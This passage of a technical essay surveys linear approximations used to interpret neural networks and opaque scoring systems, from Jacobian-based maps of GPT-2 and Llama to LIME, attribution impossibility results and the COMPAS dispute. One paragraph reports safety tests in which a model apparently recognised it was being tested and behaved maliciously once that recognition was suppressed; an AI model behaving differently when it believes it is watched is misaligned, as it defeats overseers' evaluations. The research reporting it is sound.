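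Finding a frozen map also requires internal access, because many linear maps fit a single input and its output. If an input with values 1 and 2 gives an output of 4, then weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 1, or 0 and 2 all reproduce that output exactly. Only someone who can see the gates can tell which weights the network used.

### One fit for all the digits

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to a network with one hidden layer. The formulas need only the weights and a description of the inputs. Belrose and Rigg applied them to a ReLU network that takes a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit and outputs a score for each of the ten digits.

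They described the images of each digit by a Gaussian distribution with the same average and covariances as the real images. Together the ten distributions form a Gaussian mixture. The least-squares formula from the second section needs the covariance between inputs and outputs, which for a mixture has two parts:

Cov(x, f(x)) = average covariance within each digit + covariance between the digits' averages

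Within one digit the inputs are Gaussian, so Stein's lemma gives the covariance between inputs and outputs from the network's weights and the share of inputs that switch on each unit. The part of the covariance that comes from differences between digits needs only the average image and average output for each digit. The full mixture isn't Gaussian, so the fitted weights are not exactly the network's average slopes, but they still minimise the squared error.

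At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs for images drawn from the mixture. Belrose and Rigg could not calculate the approximation entirely by formula, because 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and a table of their covariances would have about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started from the coefficients for independent Gaussian pixels, which are easy to compute, and refined them by gradient descent on images from the mixture.

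The network contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, so a score of 95% doesn't mean that it multiplies pairs of pixels. Quadratic models also explained about 97% of the variance for both networks A and B, although the two combine their inputs differently.

Belrose and Rigg repeated the fits at many points during training. The linear fit suddenly became much worse between 500 and 1,000 steps and continued to worsen until about 4,000, while the quadratic fit hardly changed. They conclude that the network first learned features that a linear model can capture, then began to use relationships between pairs of pixels. Both fits had improved in the first few hundred steps, as if the network were becoming simpler, but this improvement disappeared under a different measure of error. The later worsening of the linear fit appeared under both measures, so it is much better supported.

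A global fit can therefore detect a change in the kind of function that a network computes. It can't show which units changed.

### Removing what the fit found

The linear fit is a table of weights with 784 rows and ten columns. Belrose and Rigg used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to rewrite the table in terms of ten directions, ordered by how strongly the fit responds to them. Each direction is a pattern of pixels. To remove a direction u of length 1 from an image x, they calculated

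x − (u·x)u

Removing a direction from an image subtracts the part that matches the direction's pattern and leaves the rest unchanged. Removing the four strongest directions from every test image lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%. With all ten removed, the network did about as well as random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

This is causal evidence because Belrose and Rigg changed the images and ran the original network on them. A good fit on its own shows only that certain patterns vary together with the output.

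Removing all ten directions was bound to make the linear fit fail, because it uses only those directions, but the network could have kept working. For example, if a network computes |x1| + 0.1·x2 from independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the linear fit gives x1 a weight of zero and finds only x2, yet removing x2 leaves 97% of the output's variance. The digit network's accuracy, however, closely tracked that of its approximations as it fell, so the linear fit had found patterns that the network depended on.

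Belrose and Rigg do not report the effect of removing four other directions, such as the ones along which the images vary most, and this weakens the result somewhat. The altered images also look different from anything in the training data, which could have caused some of the lost accuracy.

The experiment concerns patterns in the input and doesn't identify the hidden units that respond to them. An outsider who can submit any image could estimate the same linear fit, remove the same directions and observe the same drop in accuracy.

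### Following a small push through GPT-2

A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each input near one particular set of input values. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can calculate one for any stage of the network. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used Jacobians to predict how a small change inside GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, travels through the remaining layers.

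GPT-2 holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph followed the list for the last token in the prompt and kept the other tokens' lists fixed. They chose a concept such as toxicity, averaged the lists for toxic and non-toxic prompts at each layer, and took the difference between the two averages as that layer's concept direction. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the list pushes the network towards the concept.

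Suppose three layers multiply a push by 1.5, 0.8 and 2. A push of size 1 then has a final size of 2.4 if it starts before the first layer, 1.6 before the second and 2 before the third. In GPT-2-large the multipliers would be tables of 1,280 by 1,280 numbers. Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced these to 32 by 32. One of the 32 dimensions is the concept direction, and they chose the other 31 to capture where a push along it tends to spread. The reduced model is

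next state = A · (current state) + B · (push)

A and B are different at each layer, and both come from the network's own Jacobians.

To test the model, they added and subtracted a small push before each layer of the full network and measured the change in the final concept score on new prompts. They used rank correlation to compare the predicted and measured effects across layers for ten tasks, including sentiment, irony and hate speech. The correlation is 1 if the model ranks the layers by effect in exactly the right order.

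| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The reduced model also helped in choosing where to push. If effort is the sum of the squared pushes, the least-effort way to raise the final score by 1 in the three-layer example is to push before every layer in proportion to its effect, by 0.19, 0.13 and 0.16. This takes an effort of 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a single push of 0.5 before the last layer. In GPT-2-large, spreading the push equally over all the layers usually took two to five times as much effort as the plan from the reduced model, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

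These are good predictions of the effects of small perturbations in GPT-2-large. The trend with model size is less certain because it is based on three models from one old family, the largest with fewer than a billion parameters. The trend also didn't hold uniformly across tasks.

The model applies only to a fixed context. In GPT-2, earlier tokens cannot receive information from later ones, so holding them fixed introduces no error when the push is to the last token. But changing an earlier word changes the Jacobians, so the model has to be rebuilt. The pushes it describes are also far smaller than the difference between two ordinary prompts. It can predict that a push towards toxicity will have the most effect at a certain layer, but it does not explain why the network scored a particular comment as toxic.

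### What inputs can drive and outputs can show

Kalman asked whether the input can affect a system's state and whether the state affects the output. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) turns these questions into measurements that apply near one input to a trained network. A hidden unit is highly controllable if small changes to the input change it a lot, and highly observable if small changes to it change the output a lot. Moon multiplies the tables of these two properties together to find the internal directions that carry most of the signal, then ranks units by how much they contribute to those directions.

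Moon's first example has one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the figures are:

| Unit | Slope with respect to the input | Direct slope of the output with respect to the unit | Moon's importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, unit 1 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 |
| First layer, unit 2 | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Second layer, unit 1 | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 |
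| Second layer, unit 2 | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 |

The method gives the highest score to a unit that it counts as completely unobservable. It includes only direct connections to the output, so every unit before the last hidden layer gets an observability of zero, even though it affects the output through later units. With a single input, the scores are also proportional to the squares of the slopes in the second column. The ranking therefore depends only on how strongly the input drives each unit, and a unit with no route to the output could rank first.

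If we include the indirect routes, Moon's weights give the output a total slope of about 0.27 with respect to the first unit in the first layer and −0.37 with respect to the second. Multiplying each by that unit's slope with respect to the input gives contributions of 0.20 and 0.09, which add up to the network's overall slope of 0.29. The second unit contributes nearly a third of the overall slope, although Moon's score for it is about a tenth of the first unit's.

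Moon's other example, with six hidden units, shows how much these measurements depend on the input. At (0.3, −0.2) the strength of the main internal direction was 0.198. At (−2, −2), where most of the units were nearly off, it was 0.060, and different units contributed most. Moon presents the method as a starting point and has not yet applied it to a large network.

### Averaging slopes over related facts

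Researchers sometimes average the Jacobians from several inputs, which gives a fit between local and global. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* to study how language models retrieve stored facts.

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a model has to turn its internal representation of Miles Davis into the word for his instrument. Hernandez and colleagues calculated the Jacobian of this step for eight musicians and averaged the Jacobians into one linear map. They then checked whether the map gave the same next word as the full model for other musicians. They tested 47 relations this way, mostly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

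For 48% of the relations, the linear map matched GPT-J's answers for more than half of the subjects. For company chief executives, none of the linear methods tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. Someone who saw only the correct answers could not have known that the model retrieved only some kinds of fact in a nearly linear way.

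Hernandez and colleagues also ran a causal test. They used the map in reverse to calculate how to change the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar", made the change, and ran the rest of the network. These edits worked best for the relations where the map predicted best.

The maps could sometimes recover facts that the outputs did not contain. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again, GPT-J completed it with "Oslo". Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was true 2% of the time, compared with 54% for the linear map applied to the representation of the subject.

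*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examines why some relations are more linear than others. It reports a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. The researchers then measured what the model was inclined to say about each subject after a neutral phrase, "is known for". This measure used no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations it correlated at 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. Linearity may therefore depend largely on how prominent the answer is in the model's representation of the subject.

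Rohweder and colleagues also found problems with the original dataset. Scoring uses only the first token of an answer, so a map gets credit for "University" whichever university the model's full answer would name. OLMo gave that token for 54 of 91 people. OLMo also seemed to confuse some obscure people with better-known ones, such as the actor Barry Sobel with the rabbi Henry Sobel. Some of the reported successes are therefore weaker evidence about factual recall than they appear.

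### Averaging slopes over everything

Researchers at Anthropic extended the averaging to varied text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over a thousand prompts and all later token positions. The resulting matrix replaces every layer after a chosen one, and applying it to the model's internal state gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

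Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that Stein's lemma does not justify treating the averaged table as a best linear approximation, because the lemma assumes Gaussian inputs and the internal states of transformers are far from Gaussian. A few values in these states are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Ostrow and colleagues also point out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. For example, a ReLU can have an average slope of 0.5 even though its slope is always 0 or 1. The effect can be more extreme with matrices. If a network rotates its internal state 90 degrees to the left in one context and 90 degrees to the right in another, the average of the two Jacobians is a matrix of zeros.

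Their analysis suggests that the lens works like a low-pass filter across the text. It keeps effects that stay steady from one token to the next and are similar in different contexts, and suppresses effects that change quickly, so a text's overall topic would come through better than each word's grammatical role. A word the lens does not show may still strongly affect the model's answer.

In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model answered. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the corresponding internal directions, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it otherwise hadn't. This change in behaviour is much stronger evidence than the words themselves that recognising a test had affected what the model did.

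### An exact linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes every input-dependent multiplier in a language model, as in the Swish example. This turns the whole model into a linear map that reproduces the original output for a single prompt.

Besides gates like the one in Swish, a transformer's normalisation and attention also need freezing. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size. For the list (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). Golden keeps the divisor fixed at 3.54. In attention, if the model gives "bridge" a weight of 0.9 and "Marin" a weight of 0.1, Golden treats both weights as constants.

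Everything that remains is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The layers then combine into one table of weights for each token, and the output is

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i at the start of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each list has 3,072 numbers, so each table has about 9.4 million entries.

Golden tested this on several families of models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The linear map reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. Multiplying the same input by the ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output. For Swish at x = 2, it would give 1.091 × 2 = 2.18 instead of 1.76.

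Although the tables are large, a few directions accounted for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden translated the strongest directions in Qwen 3 14B's later layers into words. The words included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", as well as "only", which the model predicted.

### What the frozen terms hide

The map fails even for nearby inputs because the real gates, divisors and attention weights change with the input. If the list (3, 4) doubles to (6, 8), the true divisor also doubles and the normalised result stays at (0.85, 1.13), whereas the frozen divisor gives (1.70, 2.26). A language model contains many such steps in sequence, so the errors compound. Golden calls the map "pointwise linear" for this reason. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, could suggest that the map works in a small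 region around the prompt, but the text explains that it does not.

Golden replies that nobody needs the points between token embeddings, since a language model only receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But replacing one word with another changes the input much more than a small perturbation does, so it also requires a new map.

The very small error confirms that Golden did the calculation correctly, but it is not evidence that the map explains the output, because infinitely many linear maps would reproduce a single output just as accurately. The argument for Golden's map is that it consists of multipliers the model actually used.

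Even so, researchers have some choice about which multipliers to freeze. Llama models multiply the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Golden freezes the Swish and lets the second sum vary. A small version of this step is Swish(x1)·x2, which outputs 0.73 when both inputs are 1. Freezing the Swish gives weights of 0 and 0.73, which attributes the whole output to x2. Freezing x2 and the gate inside the Swish instead gives weights of 0.73 and 0, which attributes the whole output to x1. Both maps are exact, but in the real calculation the output falls to zero if either input does.

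Golden's best evidence that the maps contain something meaningful comes from applying one to a new prompt. Golden calculated a map for "The Golden Gate", which a model continues with "Bridge", and mixed its output into an intermediate layer while the model processed other text. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden describes these as pilot results, with one example from each of three models. They suggest that the map carries the concept of the bridge, but they don't answer the original question of how the model arrived at that map.

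Freezing the attention weights and gates fixes most of a language model's decisions, because attention determines which words the model uses and the gates determine which of its units respond to them. Suppose a model is given a loan application and outputs "refuse". The frozen map reproduces the refusal and divides it exactly among the words of the application, perhaps with a large share for "unemployed". If the applicant had written "employed", the model would have computed new attention weights and gates, so the old map cannot predict the result.

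## Linear fits to the decisions of deployed models

An outsider who can't see a model's weights can change "unemployed" to "employed" in a loan application, submit it again and compare the two decisions. After many such changes, they can fit a linear model that gives each detail of an application a coefficient. These fits often predict decisions well, and they can show that a detail affects the decision if the outsider changed it deliberately. They are much weaker evidence of why the model made a decision, and a fit with the wrong functional form can give a nonzero coefficient to an input that the model never used.

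### Turning prompts and answers into numbers

A linear fit requires numerical inputs and outputs, but a language model takes in and returns text. Researchers usually write a prompt template and vary a few attributes in it. For example, they might ask a model to choose between two flats that differ in size and quietness. They would then put both attributes on a common scale and record how far flat A exceeds flat B on each.

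The answer is either "A" or "B", which they can code as 1 or 0. A straight line fitted to ones and zeros can predict impossible probabilities, such as 1.2. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the log-odds of the choice:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …

Here p is the probability of choosing A, each d is a difference between the flats, and each b is a decision weight. The log-odds are zero when p is 0.5, and they have no upper or lower limit. Suppose a is zero and the weights are 3 for size and 2 for quietness. If flat A is larger by 0.5 and less quiet by 0.4, the log-odds are 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the probability of choosing A is 0.67.

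The same change in log-odds can change a probability by very different amounts. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.67, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97.

The constant a shows whether the model favours the option in position A when the two flats are equal. If the researchers always put the larger flat first, they can't tell a preference for size from a preference for the first option, so they need to vary the order. They also can't fit a weight for anything they didn't record.

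### What changes once a model is in use

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fitted decision weights to the decisions of two OpenAI language models. They kept conditions fixed by asking for each decision in a separate conversation, using dated versions of the models, and setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to zero. People who use a deployed model rarely do any of this.

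In an ordinary conversation, the model's input also includes the earlier text. If a user has mentioned working night shifts, the model may give more weight to quietness when it compares flats. A fit to many users' conversations would average over such differences, so its weights might not describe the model's behaviour in any single conversation.

Deployed models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "A" once and "B" the next time. Researchers can estimate the probability of "A" by repeating the prompt. If the true probability is 0.67, the share of "A" answers in 100 repeats will typically be within about 0.05 of it. Randomness can remain even when researchers try to remove it. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that outputs vary with identical inputs and settings.

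If a model's owner replaces it with a new version under the same name, the old fit no longer describes the model in use. Real inputs can also differ greatly from the tested ones, and the fitted weights depend on the inputs. For example, an auditor might test a model with a five-attribute template when the real input is a ten-page loan file with a covering letter. A model can also respond differently to an auditor's test prompts than to real inputs.

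### Paramorphic models of human judgement

Psychologists fitted linear weights to human decisions long before language models existed. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. The best linear combination of the nine correlated at 0.948 with the first judge's ratings and 0.829 with the second's.

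The judges rated the same people again several days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.876 for the first judge and 0.836 for the second. Hoffman corrected for this inconsistency by dividing each model's correlation with its judge's ratings by the square root of that judge's repeat correlation. This gave just over 1 for the first judge and 0.907 for the second. The linear model therefore explained all the consistent variance in the first judge's ratings, but left 17.7% of it unexplained in the second's.

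Hoffman argued that even perfectly predicting a judge's ratings would not reveal the judge's mental process. A judge who adds two scores, X + Y, gives the same ratings as one who calculates √(X² + Y² + 2XY), as long as the total is positive. Hoffman used the mineralogical term "paramorphic" for models that predict judgments but do not necessarily describe the process behind them. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so a correct chemical formula does not identify which of the two a crystal is.

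Hoffman also compared the fitted weights with the judges' own accounts. The fitted weight for each piece of information was

w = βr/R²

where β is its regression coefficient, r is its correlation with the ratings, and R is the correlation between the ratings and the whole linear model. These weights add up to 1. Each judge divided 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to how much they thought each one mattered.

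The second judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights. The first judge's points agreed less closely, although the linear model predicted that judge's ratings almost perfectly. The first judge may have been wrong about what mattered, but if the nine pieces of information were correlated, other sets of weights, possibly including the judge's own, could have predicted the ratings nearly as well.

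Another psychologist, rating how sociable people were, reported ignoring scores near the average and considering some scores only in pairs. Hoffman built a model to match this description, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a linear model. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. The result is weak evidence for this, because a linear model can predict well even when the inputs interact, as it did for network B, and the more complex model may have described the psychologist's method badly.

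### Fitting a line around one decision

A loan applicant usually wants to know about one decision, and weights averaged over thousands of applications may not help. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that fits a linear surrogate model around a single input. For a text, it works as follows:

1. List the words in the text.
2. Make many altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
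3. Query the model with each copy and record the probability it gives to the answer of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model to the probabilities, with the closest copies counting most, and keep only a few words so that people can read the result.

Suppose a lender's model refuses applications that mention either unemployment or missed payments, and one application mentions both. With two phrases, we can try all four versions of the application, keeping or removing each phrase. We define the distance as the number of phrases removed, and choose σ so that a version with one phrase removed gets half the weight of the original.

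| Version of the application | Probability of refusal | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 1 |
| Without "unemployed" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Without "missed payments" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Without either | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The fitted line is 0.71 plus 0.11 for each phrase present. Removing "unemployed" alone would not change the probability of refusal, though an applicant might conclude from the line that it would lower the probability by 0.11. Removing "missed payments" as well would lower it by 0.8. If the investigator had defined closeness so that all four versions counted equally, each phrase would have received 0.4 instead of 0.11, even though the model would be the same.

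Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, adds that LIME's explanations are themselves uncertain, for example because a different random set of copies can produce different weights.

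LIME has an important advantage over Hoffman's regressions because the investigator changes the inputs and runs the model again. If removing text changes the output, something in that text must have mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

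The fit shows that these words affected the classification and roughly how much. The researchers found the likely reason in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone with access only to the model's outputs could have found the influential words in the same way, but not these counts.

### What attribution scores can't tell you

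LIME is one of several methods that score each input feature for its contribution to a decision. Two others, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the model's output on the input with its output on a baseline, which might be a blank image or the whole training set. SHAP divides the difference between these outputs among the features using a formula from game theory. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

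*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. This is a property of the method, and the model itself can be very nonlinear.

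A small example shows the problem. Let x be an applicant's savings, with a baseline of 0, and suppose the applicant has x = 1. Two models score the application:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant. Because there is only one feature, a complete method has to give it an attribution of 1 in both models. But saving a little more would raise the output of f and lower the output of g, which falls after its peak at x = 0.5. The applicant therefore can't tell from the positive attribution whether to save more.

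The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, such as rising or falling with savings. Call the test's sensitivity the chance that it detects one behaviour when it is present, and its specificity the chance that it correctly rejects that behaviour when the other is present. Take each for whichever possible model gives the worst result. Then

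sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is no better than guessing in the worst case.

This result requires that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to include ones that behave in the chosen way near the input and are continuous and piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this last condition, but purely linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME.

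Real networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions. LIME and methods based on local slopes could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

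*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the two-phrase example, a score of 0.8 for the pair would have given the applicant information that single scores could not.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model repeatedly to find out. An applicant who wants to know whether more savings would help, for example, can try several higher amounts. This answers the question directly for that applicant, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer.

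### The COMPAS score and race

The best-known dispute about a fitted decision model concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that courts and prisons in the United States use to rate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the score from a questionnaire and keeps the details secret. COMPAS isn't a neural network, but outsiders who study it also have to infer a calculation from its results. They have only recorded cases, so they can't change one answer and see what happens to the score.

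Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The output was whether a defendant's score was low, or medium to high. These are some of the fitted weights, in log-odds:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
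| Under 25, compared with 25 to 45 | 1.308 |
| Over 45, compared with 25 to 45 | −1.356 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 |
| Black, compared with white | 0.477 |

ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for criminal history, later offences, age and sex.

The 45% applies to one kind of defendant. The regression's constant, −1.526, gives a white man aged 25 to 45, with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new offence within two years, a 17.9% chance of a higher score. Adding the weight on race, 0.477, to the log-odds raises this to 25.9%, which is 45% more. If the same man had five prior offences, the same weight would raise his chance from 45.5% to 57.3%, which is only 26% more.

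A larger problem is that the regression can give race a weight even if the score doesn't depend on it. Suppose a score depends only on age, and falls steeply for young adults and slowly for older ones. The data contain three people from two groups:

| Person | Actual score | Straight line in age, plus group | Bent line in age, no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, aged 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Group Y, aged 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
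| Group X, aged 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group Y, aged 20 | not in the data | 3 | 4 |

The straight-line model is 6 − 0.1 × age, minus 1 for anyone in group Y. It fits all three people perfectly and makes it look as though being in group Y lowers the score. The bent line fits just as well without using the group. Only a new case, such as a 20-year-old from group Y, could show which model is right.

Hoffman had worried about a similar error, in which a regression gives weight to an input that the judge ignores. Suppose a judge uses school grades and ignores the father's IQ, which correlates with grades. Hoffman showed that the regression would give the father's IQ no weight if its correlation with the judgement came entirely through the grades. But that calculation uses ordinary correlations, which measure straight-line relationships, so it doesn't rule out the error when a relationship is nonlinear.

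### Finding the bend in age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that COMPAS depends on age in this way. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score, a weighted sum in which age and age at first arrest lower the score. If the formula is right, someone with no criminal history who was just arrested for the first time should have the lowest possible score for their age, and the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line.

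When Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores, the lower edge was bent. For the general score, they estimated these slopes:

| Age | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.032 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

Being ten years older therefore lowered the score by 0.56 for someone in their twenties but by only 0.21 for someone in their sixties. The violence score bent even more sharply, with a slope of −0.205 up to about age 22 and −0.025 after 48.

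The researchers used the lower edge because they lacked much of the questionnaire, including every item on work, education and drug use. In an ordinary regression, the effects of these missing answers could have appeared as effects of age. Their method instead assumes that the score is a sum of separate terms, that the terms for criminal history and the other sections can never lower it, and that the data contain someone at almost every age with the lowest possible value on all of those terms. They could check the last assumption only for the items they had, and they write that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

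They then subtracted the estimated age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 in their most accurate method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

However, a small improvement in prediction is not good evidence that the difference between groups is negligible. If half the defendants belonged to one group, and race had no correlation with the other inputs, an average gap of about 0.21 in the raw score would be enough to produce the improvement in the linear model. For young defendants, the score falls by that much over nearly four years of age. The gap would not show that COMPAS used race or a proxy for it, since answers missing from the data could also produce it.

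Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as assuming a linear effect of age. The table that ProPublica published uses three age bands, so the criticism doesn't quite match it, but the bands have a similar weakness. They treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same, while the estimated age curve puts their scores 0.74 apart. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger than white defendants. If this was also true within the bands, the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

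### The replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and criticized the regression models, among other things, as misspecified. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show bias. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the regression on the grounds that it had adjusted for differences in reoffending, criminal history, age and sex. But adjusting for age works only if the model gets the shape of age's effect roughly right.

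Northpointe later replied to Rudin and colleagues as well. Their *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the company as calling the formula in its guide a "clearly informal description" and saying that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. This reply suggests that the formula left out a transformation of age, which would support Rudin and colleagues' main claim. The company also described the model as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs.

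Northpointe also pointed out that Rudin and colleagues had measured criminal history by charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. Using charges, Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and the general score, but the pattern was somewhat clearer when they repeated the analysis with arrests. An input can therefore look unimportant because the investigator recorded the wrong version of it.

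ProPublica's other main finding didn't depend on a fitted model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. This difference in error rates is real whatever the shape of the age curve. But it is weak evidence about the cause, since Rudin and colleagues report that a simple model based only on age is just as unfair by this measure.

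The regression shows that race helped to predict the score after certain adjustments. It doesn't establish that race, or a proxy for it, affected the calculation, so we can't use the weight on race to measure the size of any such effect. Someone with the formula could compare the scores of two defendants who differed in just one answer. Without the formula, there is fairly strong evidence that the score depends nonlinearly on age, but we can't determine whether race or a proxy affected the score.

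### Recovering weights that researchers planted

Researchers can change a language model's inputs and even choose the right answer in advance, as they do when they plant hidden objectives. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat and Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each decision involved two options that differed on five attributes.

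The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The option with the larger weighted sum was the better one. They trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights, then collected 50 more per character and fitted a logistic regression to the new choices.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlations among the planted weights, the weights fitted to the models' choices, and the reported weights.

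| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fitted and reported weights, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Fitted weights and reports from the original, untrained models | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The first row is good evidence that a linear fit can recover decision weights from outputs alone, at least when the true rule is linear and the investigators know which five attributes to include. The match is imperfect, partly because the models may not have learned the planted weights exactly and partly because 50 choices can't determine five weights precisely. Choices also provide little information about the overall size of the weights. If a character always picks the option with the larger weighted sum, doubling all five weights doesn't change its choices.

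The models' reports contained information about their decisions, since the untrained models could not guess the weights. But with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. After the models were trained to report accurately, their reports accounted for about 55%. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection. Learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

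They repeated the experiment with 100 new characters, for whom the models had no planted preferences. Training in accurate reporting again helped, raising the correlation between fitted and reported weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But there were no true weights to check the reports against. If a model reported that price affected its choices and the fitted weight on price was zero, the report could be wrong, or the model could be using price in a way that a linear fit misses, such as rejecting anything above a limit.

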